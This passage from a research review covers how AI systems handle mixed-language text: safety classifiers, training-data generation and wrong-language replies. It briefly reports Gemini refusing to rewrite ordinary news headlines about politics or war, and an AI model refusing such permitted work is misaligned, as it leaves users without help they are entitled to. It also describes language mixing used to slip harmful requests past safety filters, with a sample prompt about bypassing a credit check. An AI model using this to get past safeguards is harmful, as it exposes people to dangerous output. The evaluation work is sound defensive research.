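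MrGuard is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that explains its reasoning before giving a label. Yang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 English examples and translations of 2,000 of them into each of four languages, then used reinforcement learning on prompts of increasing difficulty. They measured difficulty by having GPT-4o mini add slang and local references to a translated prompt, translating the result back into English, and comparing it with the original. Prompts whose meaning seemed to have drifted further appeared later in training. For the mixed-language test, they combined English with one other language at a time, producing prompts such as "How to 绕过 the bank's 信用审查?" (the Chinese means "bypass" and "credit check").

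The table gives F1 scores. Aegis is an English safety dataset that other researchers translated and mixed. The CSRT prompts mix many languages at once.

| Guard and test | English | Another language | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B, Aegis | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B, Aegis | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| PolyGuard 7B, CSRT | 94.1 | not tested | 88.6 |
| X-Guard | 97.2 | 70.4 | 82.5 (sandwich) |
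| MrGuard, MultiJail | 98.2 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| MrGuard, XSafety | 92.7 | 92.1 | 91.5 |

The MrGuard scores for other languages come from three languages absent from its training. On Aegis, PolyGuard did worse on mixed prompts than on English ones but better than on full translations, and the gap was widest for the smallest version. This fits Akinode and colleagues' finding that English words often help a model understand a prompt in a language it knows less well. Better understanding is an advantage for a guard because it does not answer the prompt and so cannot give a harmful answer.

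Comparisons between rows are unreliable. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 55.6 on Upadhayay and Behzadan's sandwich prompts and 8.7 on Yang and colleagues' version. Upadhayay and Behzadan used only 100 prompts, half of them safe, so X-Guard's 83% accuracy on them has a margin of error of about seven points. X-Guard's average across 132 languages is lower, but the translation model handles many of those languages poorly, while four of the five sandwich languages were in that model's original training. X-Guard is also designed for prompts in which each piece is in one language. A sentence like "Mujhe ek blue umbrella chahiye" can't be divided that way, and X-Guard's developers didn't test word-level mixing.

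MrGuard's small losses look better than they are. Yang and colleagues treated every MultiJail and XSafety prompt as unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. With no safe prompts there can be no false alarms, and F1 depends only on R, the share of unsafe prompts that the guard catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R}$$

A score of 98.2 then means it caught 96.5% of the prompts, and 96.7 means about 93.6%. Mixing therefore nearly doubled the share of missed prompts, from 3.5% to about 6.4%.

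Safety classifiers can evidently also be robust to mixed-language text without training on it. WildGuard and GuardReasoner both trained only on English, but on the MultiJail mixes WildGuard fell from 95.2 to 81.8, while GuardReasoner fell from 95.4 to 93.0. Like MrGuard, GuardReasoner produces reasoning along with its label, and Yang and colleagues attribute the robustness to that reasoning.

### Requests unlike the training mixes

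Kabir and colleagues also tested PolyGuard and IndicGuard on their Bangla prompts. PolyGuard's training data had no Bangla, and neither guard's training data included purpose-made mixed-language text. The scores are macro-F1 for classifying text as safe or unsafe.

| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 77.4 | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| IndicGuard | 75.8 | 74.9 | 56.6 |

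Word replacement lowered these guards' scores by less than two points, while romanization lowered them by 19. The mixed prompts are therefore not much harder than plain Bangla for a multilingual guard, and BanglaShield's 88.3 on them is weak evidence that it can handle difficult mixing. The mixed test prompts were also made with the same translation model, alignment program and replacement rate as the training prompts. Anything the classifier learned from the quirks of those tools, such as treating a stray "for" as normal, would help it only on this test.

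The dataset also leaves out a form that Bangla speakers are likely to use. In the mixed prompts, the Bangla words stay in Bangla script, and in the romanized prompts, the program swapped no words. Someone asking how to get help from a seller might type:

> Bikretar kache kibhabe help chaibo?

BanglaShield may handle text that is both romanized and mixed-language, because it was trained on each feature separately, but Kabir and colleagues didn't test the combination. Their romanized prompts also came from a single model, whose spelling is probably more regular than that of people typing on their phones.

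IndicGuard's results give a rough idea of how far a guard's score can drop on a test set from another source. It scored about 88 in Bangla on Bramhecha and colleagues' own test set, which they translated in the same way as the training data, but 76 on Kabir and colleagues' prompts in the same language and script. Different labelling rules account for some of the gap, but a similar drop would leave BanglaShield close to the guards it beat. Kabir and colleagues have released the classifier, so anyone could test it on existing collections of romanized and mixed Bangla comments. Those collections cover offensive language rather than dangerous requests, so they would test only part of what a guard has to do.

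## Performance on naturally occurring mixed-language text

BanglaShield's test prompts came from the same tools as its training prompts, and several of the other studies on synthetic mixes share this design. High scores on such tests don't show how much the training helps with messages that bilingual people write for their own reasons.

### How people's mixes differ from generated ones

Heredia, Barnes and Soroa (2025), in *EuskañolDS*, collected Basque–Spanish mixes from tweets and parliamentary transcripts. One of the tweets reads:

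> bihar zazpi terditan gora y yo me muerooooooo

It means "tomorrow up at seven thirty and I'm going to die". The first four words are Basque and the rest are Spanish. To make a synthetic mix with the same meaning, a developer might write the sentence out in standard Basque and have a program replace two words with Spanish dictionary entries:

> Bihar zazpi y erdietan jaikiko naiz eta morir naiz.

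The person switches to Spanish once, at the start of the second clause, and stays in Spanish. The program switches in and out of Spanish twice. Its first switch splits the phrase for "half past seven". Its second puts a Spanish infinitive ("to die") where Basque needs a future form, so the Basque auxiliary "naiz" no longer has a verb that fits it. Unlike the program, the person uses "terditan", a spoken contraction of "eta erdietan", leaves out the verb for getting up, and writes "muerooooooo", a nonstandard spelling.

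The person also had a reason to switch, probably to make the complaint funnier. Heredia, Barnes and Soroa found other reasons in their corpus: members of parliament quote each other in the language the other person used, and some writers switch to ask which language the reader prefers or to stress a feeling. Random switches carry none of this information. This lack could matter for safety, because someone who complains about an insult may quote it in the original language, and random switches give a classifier no training in telling the quotation from the writer's own words.

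Of the 927 examples that Heredia, Barnes and Soroa checked by hand, 74% switch languages only between sentences, 23% switch within a sentence, and 3% add an exclamation or tag in the other language. The proportions vary by source, and in the smallest group of tweets 58% switch within a sentence. They probably undercounted word-level switching, because they kept only examples with more than two words in each language and grammatical features of both. They would have excluded "Mujhe ek blue umbrella chahiye", which has only two English words. Even so, a developer who trains only on word-level mixes may be leaving out switching between sentences, which is very common in natural text.

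Rules taken from one pair of languages can also fail for another. Hindi–English speakers tend not to put an ending from one language on a root from the other, but Egyptians routinely attach Arabic prefixes to English verbs and the Arabic article to English nouns. A program that forbids switches inside words would never produce these forms.

### Comparing training data on real speech

*Data Augmentation Techniques for Machine Translation of Code-Switched Texts* (Hamed, Habash and Vu, 2023) tested several kinds of synthetic training text for translating naturally mixed Egyptian Arabic and English into English. The test sentences came from informal interviews with bilingual speakers. About 900 of the 1,400 sentences contain both languages, and the results below are for those. Hamed and colleagues trained small translation models from scratch and scored them from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures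 how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short sequences of characters and words.

They had 309,000 Arabic sentences with English translations, none of them mixed, and converted the Arabic side into mixed text in six ways:

- Dictionary replacement swaps a random 19% of the Arabic words for English dictionary entries.
- Random aligned replacement takes the English words from the sentence's own translation, using a program that matches words across the two versions.
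- Predicted replacement also takes words from the translation, but a version of mBERT chooses them. It learned from real interviews which words speakers say in English.
- The equivalence constraint allows switches only where the word orders of both languages agree.
- The Matrix Language Frame inserts English phrases into Arabic grammar.
- Back-translation uses a model that translates English into mixed Arabic–English.

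Only 0.7% of the back-translation model's training sentences were mixed, and on its first run over the English sentences it produced 109 mixed sentences and wrote the rest in plain Arabic. Hamed and colleagues fine-tuned it on real mixed sentences, added English sentences paired with copies of themselves, and searched its 19 best outputs for each sentence to find one that contained both languages. These changes raised the number of mixed sentences to 151,000.

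Three bilingual women rated 150 sentences from each method for naturalness. The table shows the share of sentences with an average rating of at least 3 out of 5. For the two grammar-based methods, the results are for the version that picks at random among the possible mixtures.

| Synthetic text added | Sentences | Rated natural (%) | chrF++, no real mixes in training | chrF++, real mixes in training |
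|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Dictionary replacement | 240,000 | 16.0 | 51.8 | 55.9 |
| Random aligned replacement | 193,000 | 47.3 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Equivalence constraint | 142,000 | 48.6 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Matrix Language Frame | 98,000 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 57.6 |
| Predicted replacement | 113,000 | 66.6 | needs real mixes | 58.0 |
| Back-translation | 151,000 | 80.0 | needs real mixes | 58.6 |

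Dictionary replacement made translation worse, by 3.2 points without real mixed-language data and by 1.4 points with it. The replacements included familiar word-sense errors. In the Arabic for "how can I turn on this light?", the program replaced the word for "turn on" with "kindle", and in a question about a postage stamp it used "impression" for "stamp". The model then trained on a mixed sentence containing "kindle" paired with a correct translation containing "turn on".

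Adding 3,300 sentences from real interviews to the training data, about 2,200 of them mixed, raised the score by 2.3 points. Without them, no synthetic method raised it by more than 1.3 points. Hamed and colleagues estimate that the 98,000 to 193,000 sentences from the grammar-based and random aligned methods helped as much as about 1,080 real mixed sentences, or one real sentence for every 90 to 180 synthetic ones.

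Part of that advantage comes from subject matter and style, since the real training sentences came from the same set of interviews as the test sentences. Real mixed-language text from restaurant reviews, for example, would probably have helped less. Still, the result agrees with Santy and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that synthetic mixed-language text was less useful than real text for fine-tuning mBERT.

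Adding each English sentence to the training data as its own translation was much simpler than any kind of mixing and helped more. A model trained only on the unmixed pairs scored 39.4, mainly because it dropped the English words in its input. When Hamed and colleagues added the English sentences, the model learned to copy English words and the score rose to 55.0. The table uses 55.0 as its baseline, so the synthetic methods had little room to raise the score further.

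Once the training data included real mixed-language text, the grammar-based and random methods gave no significant improvement. Only predicted replacement and back-translation did better, and both had been trained on those same interviews. A small natural collection may therefore be most useful for training a generator, as in the English–Spanish work of Heredia, Labaka and colleagues.

### Whether natural-looking text trains better models

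The translation scores in the last column of the table rise with naturalness. Hamed and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 across the eight versions they tested, and leaving out dictionary replacement lowers it only to about 0.93. The correlation was still 0.95 when they gave every method the same 24,800 source sentences and left the real interviews out of the translation training, so the amount of training data doesn't explain it.

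Naturalness may not be the cause, however. Only the two methods that raters liked best had access to real interviews, so their output probably also resembled the test data in vocabulary and style. The ratings are also weak evidence, because agreement between the three raters was low and all three were similar in age and schooling.

Hamed, Vu and Habash (2025) reused the same synthetic sentences for speech recognition in *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent*. A recognizer produces several possible transcripts of a recording, and a small language model helps choose the most plausible one. They used the synthetic text only to train this language model. The table shows the word error rate (lower is better) on mixed sentences from the same interviews.

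| Synthetic text added | Word errors, no real mixes in training (%) | Word errors, real mixes in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 34.4 |
| Dictionary replacement | 62.4 | 33.1 |
| Random aligned replacement | 61.7 | 32.5 |
| Equivalence constraint | 62.3 | 32.6 |
| Matrix Language Frame | 62.7 | 33.1 |
| Predicted replacement | needs real mixes | 32.5 |
| Back-translation | needs real mixes | 32.4 |

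Here every method helped, including dictionary replacement. Random aligned replacement, which needs no mixed data, was statistically as good as back-translation. (The large drop between the two columns comes mostly from real recordings, which taught the recognizer what the speakers sound like.)

The 2025 study concludes that naturalness has no reliable relation to speech recognition results. Its correlation with word errors was 0.19 without real mixed-language data and −0.56 with it. In the second case, more natural text tended to go with fewer errors, and this could easily be a real effect that a comparison of only eight methods was too small to confirm. Still, both correlations are much weaker than the near-perfect one for translation.

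The difference makes sense given what each model has to learn. A translation model learns from sentence pairs, so a wrong word in the mixed sentence teaches it a wrong meaning. The language model in a speech recognizer only has to learn which words people are likely to say, so "kindle" in an odd place does it little harm. Word errors correlated strongly (0.84) with the share of test words missing from the language model's training data, so a crude method that adds new words can still help. Hamed, Vu and Habash also suggest that the quality of the mixed sentences may matter less for a model that is still doing badly. In a sample of 100 sentences, the recognizer made mistakes related to mixing in 70, and the translation model did so in 25.

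Refusal training is closer to translation in this respect, because each request is paired with an answer that fits its meaning. A word translated in the wrong sense, such as "brazos" (the limbs) for "arms" (weapons), can harm both kinds of training, although refusals tolerate small errors better than translations do. Neither Egyptian study tested chat models, so developers can use the comparison to decide which errors to look for, but not to predict how much those errors would matter.

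### Language models on generated tests

The Egyptian experiments used models trained from scratch, and large language models have already seen a great deal of mixed text online. Researchers have tested them mostly on synthetic mixes:

- Yang and Chai (2025), in *CodeMixBench*, had GPT-4 Turbo mix English with 11 other languages in exam questions, and with four of them in maths problems and tests of truthfulness. They also collected 30 existing mixed-language datasets for other tasks, such as labelling parts of speech.
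- Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, mixed English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil at three intensities. They translated 700 items, replaced words by category and converted the result to Latin letters. (This is a different Das from the one behind SwitchMLM.)
- Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite English news headlines as Hindi–English, then tested whether models could spot the sarcastic ones.

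Every score in the table below is for synthetic test text. The mixed scores are averages over the 11 language pairs for exam questions and the four for maths. The mixed scores for *Indi-RomCoM* are at the heaviest intensity.

| Test | Model | English (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeMixBench*, exam questions | GPT-4o | 85.6 | 81.0 |
| *CodeMixBench*, maths | GPT-4 Turbo | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| *Indi-RomCoM*, seven tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 61.2 |
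| *Indi-RomCoM*, seven tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 54.1 |
| Sarcastic headlines, no examples given | Phi 4 | 69.5 | 60.4 |

The losses are moderate and depend heavily on the language. On the exam questions, GPT-4o scored 86.3% for Spanish–English, slightly above English alone, but 70.8% for Tamil–English. The English questions were a separate random sample, so differences of a point or two may reflect question difficulty. GPT-4o is also an old model.

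These figures could overstate performance on text that people type. Yang and Chai discarded any mixture that GPT-4 Turbo rated poor for naturalness, coherence or readability. This is a sensible way to remove broken sentences, but it may also remove the slang and irregular phrasing that make real messages hard, leaving only text that a model from the tested family rated as readable. Majumder and Sen's headlines have Hindi words in Hindi script, while people often type Hindi in Latin letters. *Indi-RomCoM* comes closer because its text is all in Latin letters, but software generated the spellings. Das, Parmar and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may leave out people's looser spellings and their mixing of languages within words.

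The paper's intensity levels, called 25%, 50% and 75%, also need careful interpretation, because its own measure of how many English words were replaced varies widely between tasks. At the lightest level, it is 0.004 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which means almost no mixing, but 0.85 for detecting toxic text. At the heaviest level, it is 0.98 for toxic text. The toxicity test is therefore largely a test of Hindi or Tamil in Latin letters, with little English left.

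This affects the paper's most relevant finding for safety, that most models scored under 50% on detecting toxic text. Das, Parmar and colleagues attribute the low scores to English safety training that doesn't carry over to mixed text. Unfamiliar romanized words are at least as likely a cause, since the safety classifiers in the BanglaShield tests did poorly on romanized Bangla. The scoring may also be part of the problem. The test has two labels in balanced numbers, so guessing would score about 50%, and lower scores suggest that some answers didn't match the expected format. The results table also gives identical figures for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, so at least two of those rows are probably errors.

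Training on generated mixed-language text works well when the test data comes from the same generator. Majumder and Sen trained DistilBERT, a small English encoder, on about 19,000 English headlines and then on 2,342 Hindi–English headlines generated by Gemini. It reached 84% accuracy on other Gemini headlines, while the best of four prompted chat models, Llama 3.1 with a few examples, reached 62%. They conclude that a small fine-tuned model can beat much larger ones when data is scarce.

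That may be true, but several things favoured the small model. It had trained on thousands of headlines from the same two outlets as the test, the satirical *The Onion* and *HuffPost*, so it could partly succeed by recognizing each outlet's style. It had also seen Gemini's way of mixing languages. Since DistilBERT is an English model, it probably relied mostly on the words that Gemini left in English. None of these advantages would help with a stranger's sarcastic message in romanized Hindi. Two annotators also found 15% of a sample of the translations unsatisfactory. The fine-tuned Llama models in *Indi-RomCoM*, which matched the expected answer 86% of the time, may well have benefited similarly, because they were tested on mixes of the kind they had trained on.

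Gemini declined to rewrite some of the headlines because they touched on politics, body shaming or war, so Majumder and Sen translated those by hand. If ordinary news headlines can trigger refusals, openly harmful requests will do so more often.

### Adapting a model with natural text

Kodali, Shivkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging*, used existing collections of labelled mixed text, including the SentiMix tweets, instead of generating their own. They started with XLM-R and continued its pretraining on unlabelled natural mixes from the SwitchMLM study (about 166,000 sentences of Hindi–English and 53,000 of Spanish–English). Continued pretraining can damage what a model already knew about each single language. To limit this, they moved the original model only part of the way towards the new one:

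$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{mixed}} - \theta)$$

θ stands for the original model's parameters and θ_mixed for those after the extra pretraining. The merged model is the original when λ is 0 and the fully adapted model when λ is 1. λ was chosen on validation data, and the merged model was then fine-tuned for each task. The table gives average F1 over several runs.

| Preparation before fine-tuning | Sentiment, Hindi–English (SentiMix) | Sentiment, Hindi–English (Prabhu) | Hate speech, Hindi–English | Sentiment, Spanish–English (SentiMix) |
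|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Extra pretraining on natural mixes | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Merging | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

Kodali and colleagues report that merging gains two to five points over plain fine-tuning and one to two points over extra pretraining. The differences between the averages in the last two rows are smaller and mostly within the variation between runs. The large improvement in the Spanish–English column came from the natural text, with or without merging.

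They also trained on Hindi–English and tested on Tamil–English and Malayalam–English. Merged models that had learned from mixed text scored 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for models fine-tuned on English alone. Some of what a model learns from natural mixing in one language pair therefore seems to help with another, which would be useful for languages that have no collected mixed text. The experiment doesn't include a model trained on the same amount of synthetic text, so it doesn't show whether a developer could get the same gain without collecting natural mixed text.

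### Unsafe prompts that people wrote

The Singlish study tested refusals on real forum comments placed in templates, whereas the 2026 PLACES study used whole prompts that people had written for image generators. For 2.13% of these prompts, ShieldGemma flagged the English version but not the original mixed-language one.

The 2.13% is a share of all prompts, most of which ShieldGemma considered safe in both forms. It therefore can't be compared directly with the attack success rates of 40% or 70% in studies of constructed prompts, which usually test only harmful requests. A more comparable figure is the share of prompts flagged in English that were not flagged when mixed, which was more than a fifth.

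Even the corrected figure counts only changes in a classifier's label, whether or not a prompt produces a harmful image, so it is not an attack success rate. It also depends on the English label being correct, but ShieldGemma may have been wrong in English and right about the original, or the translation may have made a prompt sound worse. Any rewording would change some borderline labels, so a fair control would be to paraphrase the English prompts in English and count the label changes. The figure also leaves out prompts that ShieldGemma flagged only in mixed form. Counting them would show whether mixing makes the classifier more lenient or merely less consistent.

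Humans wrote these mixed-language prompts, but they were trying to make a system fail and may have switched languages partly to get past a filter. The results are therefore good evidence about deliberate misuse by bilingual people but weaker evidence about everyday messages.

A test set of naturally occurring mixed-language harmful requests would be expensive to build. For their Basque–Spanish corpus, Heredia, Barnes and Soroa ran a language identifier over existing collections and kept texts it classified with less than 90% confidence. They checked 2,669 of these by hand to get 927 examples, and in the largest group of tweets only 452 of 2,000 passed. Harmful requests are rarer still. If 1% of mixed-language messages were harmful, a test with 300 harmful requests would need 30,000 confirmed mixed-language messages, which would require reading about 130,000 candidates at the pass rate for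 those tweets. Asking bilingual speakers to write harmful requests in their own style would be much cheaper, provided that the instructions don't tell them where to switch languages.

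## Wrong-language replies and lost single-language ability

Training on mixed-language text can cause problems that even a test set of natural harmful requests would not fully reveal. A model might start answering Korean speakers in English, or get worse at Korean itself. It might also become less safe, because even harmless training data can weaken refusals. A developer has to measure each of these problems separately, in addition to over-refusal.

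### Why models reply in the wrong language

Language confusion ranges from a whole reply in the wrong language to a single stray word. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, traced it inside Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly in English. They asked the model questions in 15 languages and counted the replies in which every line was in the language of the question. On average, 36.5% of replies met this standard, ranging from 8% in Hindi to 99.5% in English. A version further trained on multilingual chat data averaged 96.8%.

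Researchers call the first token in an unwanted language a reply's confusion point. Nie and colleagues replaced only that token in each faulty reply with the one the multilingual version would have chosen. This raised the average from 36.5% to 68.9%, closing more than half of the gap.

They also looked at what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. In the early and middle layers, most of the likely next tokens were English, whatever the language of the question. Tokens from the user's language overtook the English ones in the last few layers when the model answered correctly, but not when it became confused.

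Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, found a bias in the model's final step, where it scores every token in its vocabulary. The score of token i is

$$\text{score}_i = \|h\| \cdot \|e_i\| \cdot \cos(h, e_i)$$

where h is the model's last activation and e_i is the output vector of the token. A token can therefore score highly just because its vector is long. Suppose a Thai word has a vector of length 1.0 and a cosine of 0.30, while an English word has a length of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.27. Leaving out ‖h‖, which is the same for both, the Thai word scores 0.300 and the English one 0.324, although the Thai word fits better. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens in scripts other than Chinese, Japanese and Latin. This can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since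 both have many long vectors.

When Qwen3-8B slipped into another language during translation, a token in the correct language was among its top three candidates 99% of the time. These explanations require only uneven training across languages, not mixed-language text in the training data.

### Whether mixed training data causes it

Training on mixed-language text could still make language confusion worse, depending on which text the model learns to predict. In pretraining, the model predicts every token, so synthetic mixed text trains it to switch languages. In fine-tuning, developers usually train it to predict only the answer, so a mixed-language request with a single-language answer doesn't train it to switch.

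Even a slight tendency to switch would be noticeable. If the chance of an unwanted switch is p at each token, a reply of n tokens contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

assuming that the tokens are independent. With p = 0.0001 and n = 500, this is about 5%. If mixed training doubled p, nearly 10% of replies would contain a stray switch.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, measured switching before and after training on mixed text. They fine-tuned three reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering, on six kinds of data in up to seven languages, 120 combinations in all. One kind contained reasoning in which a stronger model had spontaneously mixed languages, and another contained English reasoning in which a program had replaced random steps with translations. Neither changed the models' switching much, nor did training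 on reasoning in a single language. Training on plain translation, without reasoning, had a larger effect, multiplying the odds that a model would change language between the prompt and its reasoning by about 1.4.

This is mild evidence that mixed training text doesn't cause confusion. But Lin and Jurgens measured the reasoning, not the language of the final reply, and trained each model on only about a million tokens. The models also switched languages before fine-tuning, so they may have had little left to learn.

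Training without mixed text can also change the reply language. After Krasnodębska and colleagues trained models to refuse using only English data, the share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40 points in several languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary data in one language at a time and found that a few then answered English prompts in that language. A higher rate of wrong-language replies after mixed training would therefore not prove that mixing was the cause. Testing this requires comparison with a second model trained on the same content in single languages.

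None of these studies trained a chat model on mixed-language answers and counted its wrong-language replies before and after. Until someone does, it seems sensible to mix languages in the requests and keep most answers in one language. Developers can end pretraining with single-language text, as Yoo and colleagues did.

### Training on the expected reply language

When a request mixes languages, the model also has to work out which language the user expects in reply. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) examined 335 real Korean–English conversations with chatbots and found that only 45 stated the desired language. To test whether models can infer it, they had native speakers label mixed prompts with the reply language they would expect. The speakers expected English replies to questions with English grammar and a Korean noun phrase, such as one about the purpose of a 워밍업 세트 (warm-up set).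 Gemini 3 Pro replied mainly in English to only 21.7% of such questions and GPT-5.1 to 24.4%. When a question had Korean grammar and English nouns, models replied in Korean over 99% of the time.

Both models can write English well, and all the models tested were nearly always right when the prompt named the language. Otherwise, they seem to have relied on surface clues. They were more likely to reply in Korean the more Korean letters a prompt contained, and they tended to answer in the language of the prompt's last word. An instruction explaining the rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 96.5% but lowered the score of Qwen 2.5, an open model, from 75.2% to 26.0%.

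Oh and colleagues then used DPO to train OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,079 pairs of answers to mixed prompts. In each pair, the preferred answer was in the prompt's matrix language and the rejected one was not. This is another before-and-after measurement, and only the prompts contained mixed text. The table shows the share of replies mainly in the expected language.

| Prompt | Before (%) | After (%) |
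|---|---|---|
| English question with Korean phrases | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| Korean question with English phrases | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| English instruction about a Korean text | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| Korean instruction about an English text | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| English question with Chinese phrases | 32.5 | 49.1 |
| Chinese question with English phrases | 97.4 | 95.9 |

The training prompts were like those in the first two rows, so the gain on English questions with Chinese phrases suggests that the model learned something about matrix languages in general. It still answered a third of the English questions with Korean phrases in the wrong language. With 258 such questions, the margin of error on a before-and-after difference is about eight points if the two runs are independent, so the gain in the first row is only just outside it. (The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures for this row,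 54.3% and 62.1%.)

The four-point drop in the third row could be chance, but the training data is a plausible cause. It contained only single questions, where replying in the matrix language is always right. However, an English request to edit a Korean draft should produce Korean text, while a request to explain the draft should produce English.

These scores don't show how the training affected code-switching that users want. They depend on the main language of the reply and ignore isolated foreign words, so a model could stop using such words without changing its score. The benchmark also treats only one reply language as correct for each prompt, which leaves out bilingual people who would like a mixed answer.

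### Blocking unwanted switches

Zhang and colleagues' Language Confusion Gate tries to stop wrong-language words directly by filtering the model's output one token at a time, without changing its weights. A small network takes the model's last activation and predicts which kinds of script may come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or anything else. The gate then removes likely next tokens of any disallowed kind. It never blocks symbols or the "anything else" group, and it always allows the script of the previous word.

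Zhang and colleagues trained the gate using the model's own most likely tokens as the correct answers, after dividing each token's score by the length of its vector to remove the bias described above. They tested it on translations into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The first two columns count replies containing unwanted characters. The last column counts replies containing Latin letters for sentences whose human translation also contains some, for example in a product name.

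| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese (%) | Stray Latin letters (%) | Latin letters where they may belong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 0.1 | 12.1 → 2.0 | 46.3 → 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 0.4 | 8.4 → 2.9 | 42.5 → 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 30.9 → 25.6 |

Translation quality stayed about the same. In a separate check on Qwen3-8B, the gate allowed 86.7% of the English insertions that human annotators had judged natural, so it blocked about one in eight. The share of translations containing Latin letters, in the last column, changed more. After filtering, Qwen3-8B's rate was 25.9%, a third lower than the 38.4% for human translations, although Zhang and colleagues describe the filtered rates as not much lower. Some translators would write a foreign name in the local script, so the human rate isn't a strict target, but the gate does seem to remove some switches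 that users would accept.

The gate also can't tell apart languages that share a script, so it wouldn't stop a Spanish word in an English reply, or English words in a reply in Yorùbá or romanized Hindi. It probably wouldn't undo a habit learned from mixed-language training either. The gate learns from the model's own likely words, so if training made a stray English word likely in a Korean sentence, the gate would learn to allow it.

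Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, changed the model during fine-tuning instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of separate features, some of which respond to only one language. In the tokens just before a model slipped into Chinese, the value of its Chinese feature climbed, and subtracting that feature made the slip less likely. Their training method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

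$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda \sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha_j\big)$$

Here f_s(x) is the value of feature s, which belongs to the unwanted language, while the model processes text in another language j. The threshold α_j is the feature's usual value in language j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Deng and colleagues compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning in 30 settings, covering five models, three unwanted languages (Chinese, Russian and Korean) and two sizes of training set. The share of replies containing the unwanted script fell by more than half in 23 of them. For example, stray Korean fell from 3.45% to 0.73% in Gemma 2 2B, but stray Chinese in Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%. Rewarding the model for consistent language, as DeepSeek did with R1, was less reliable and in one case raised stray Korean from 0.37% to 0.95%. Scores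 on general benchmarks mostly changed by a point or two in either direction.

The main experiments used only prompts whose ideal reply contains none of the unwanted script, so they don't test whether the method also suppresses wanted switches. I expect it to suppress some, because an English answer that explains a Chinese proverb has to quote it, and the penalty appears to treat the quoted words like any other Chinese words in English text. A developer who fine-tunes on mixed examples would also have to exempt those examples from the penalty, which would otherwise work against every deliberate switch.

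To reduce wrong-language replies, Nie and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most at confusion points in the original Llama 3 and lost the most importance in the multilingual version. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%, while scores on two general tests fell by less than two points. The multilingual version scored above 93% in every language, while the edited model reached only 40% in Korean and 50% in Japanese. These figures don't support their claim that the edit is as good as multilingual training for most languages. They tested only single-language prompts, so the effect on language switching that users want is unknown. The method also requires a multilingual version of the model for comparison, which a developer could use instead of the edited model.

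### Confused replies in a safety test

Wrong-language replies also distort safety scores. Tiny Aya's 96% safety score, for example, included the 30% of its replies that were confused. Cohere Labs volunteers wrote the harmful prompts from recent news in seven categories, such as fraud and hate speech, and mixed English with Hindi or Romanian.

Only 4% of the replies were harmful, but the ASR could rise considerably once the model understands mixed prompts better. If a share s of the confused replies became harmful, it would be

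$$\text{ASR} = 4\% + 30\% \times s$$

When English words helped Gemini 3.1 understand requests in African languages, nearly half of the recovered answers were harmful. If Tiny Aya's confused replies became harmful answers at the same rate, its ASR would be about 18%. This is only an illustration, because the models are different and the volunteers say they can't predict how the confused replies would turn out.

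Confusion was more common in the models they had fine-tuned on English data, at 44–45% of replies. Fine-tuning on English data alone can evidently make a model worse at handling mixed prompts. The volunteers suspect that refusals work reliably only when the model's activations resemble those for English, but their direct evidence is a single prompt, in which adding a Chinese character disrupted the model's attention. This preliminary community report comes from a team with little computing power that had finished only two of the four planned language pairs. They want to repeat the work on more prompts and models before relying on the explanation.

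### Ability within a single language

Training on mixed-language text halved an Indonesian model's accuracy on plain Indonesian and lowered small English–Chinese models' scores on Chinese grammar by 20 points. Adding single-language examples or using more accurate mixtures avoided such losses.

Training a model to avoid language confusion can also reduce its ability. Zhang and colleagues used ORPO, a preference method, with replies containing inserted foreign words as the rejected answers. Accuracy on exam questions in several languages fell from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the gate, accuracy hardly changed.

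Search engines show a conflict that better mixtures may not remove. Many of them use a model that turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the closest passages. The usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(q,\,p^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{p} e^{\,s(q,\,p)/\tau}}$$

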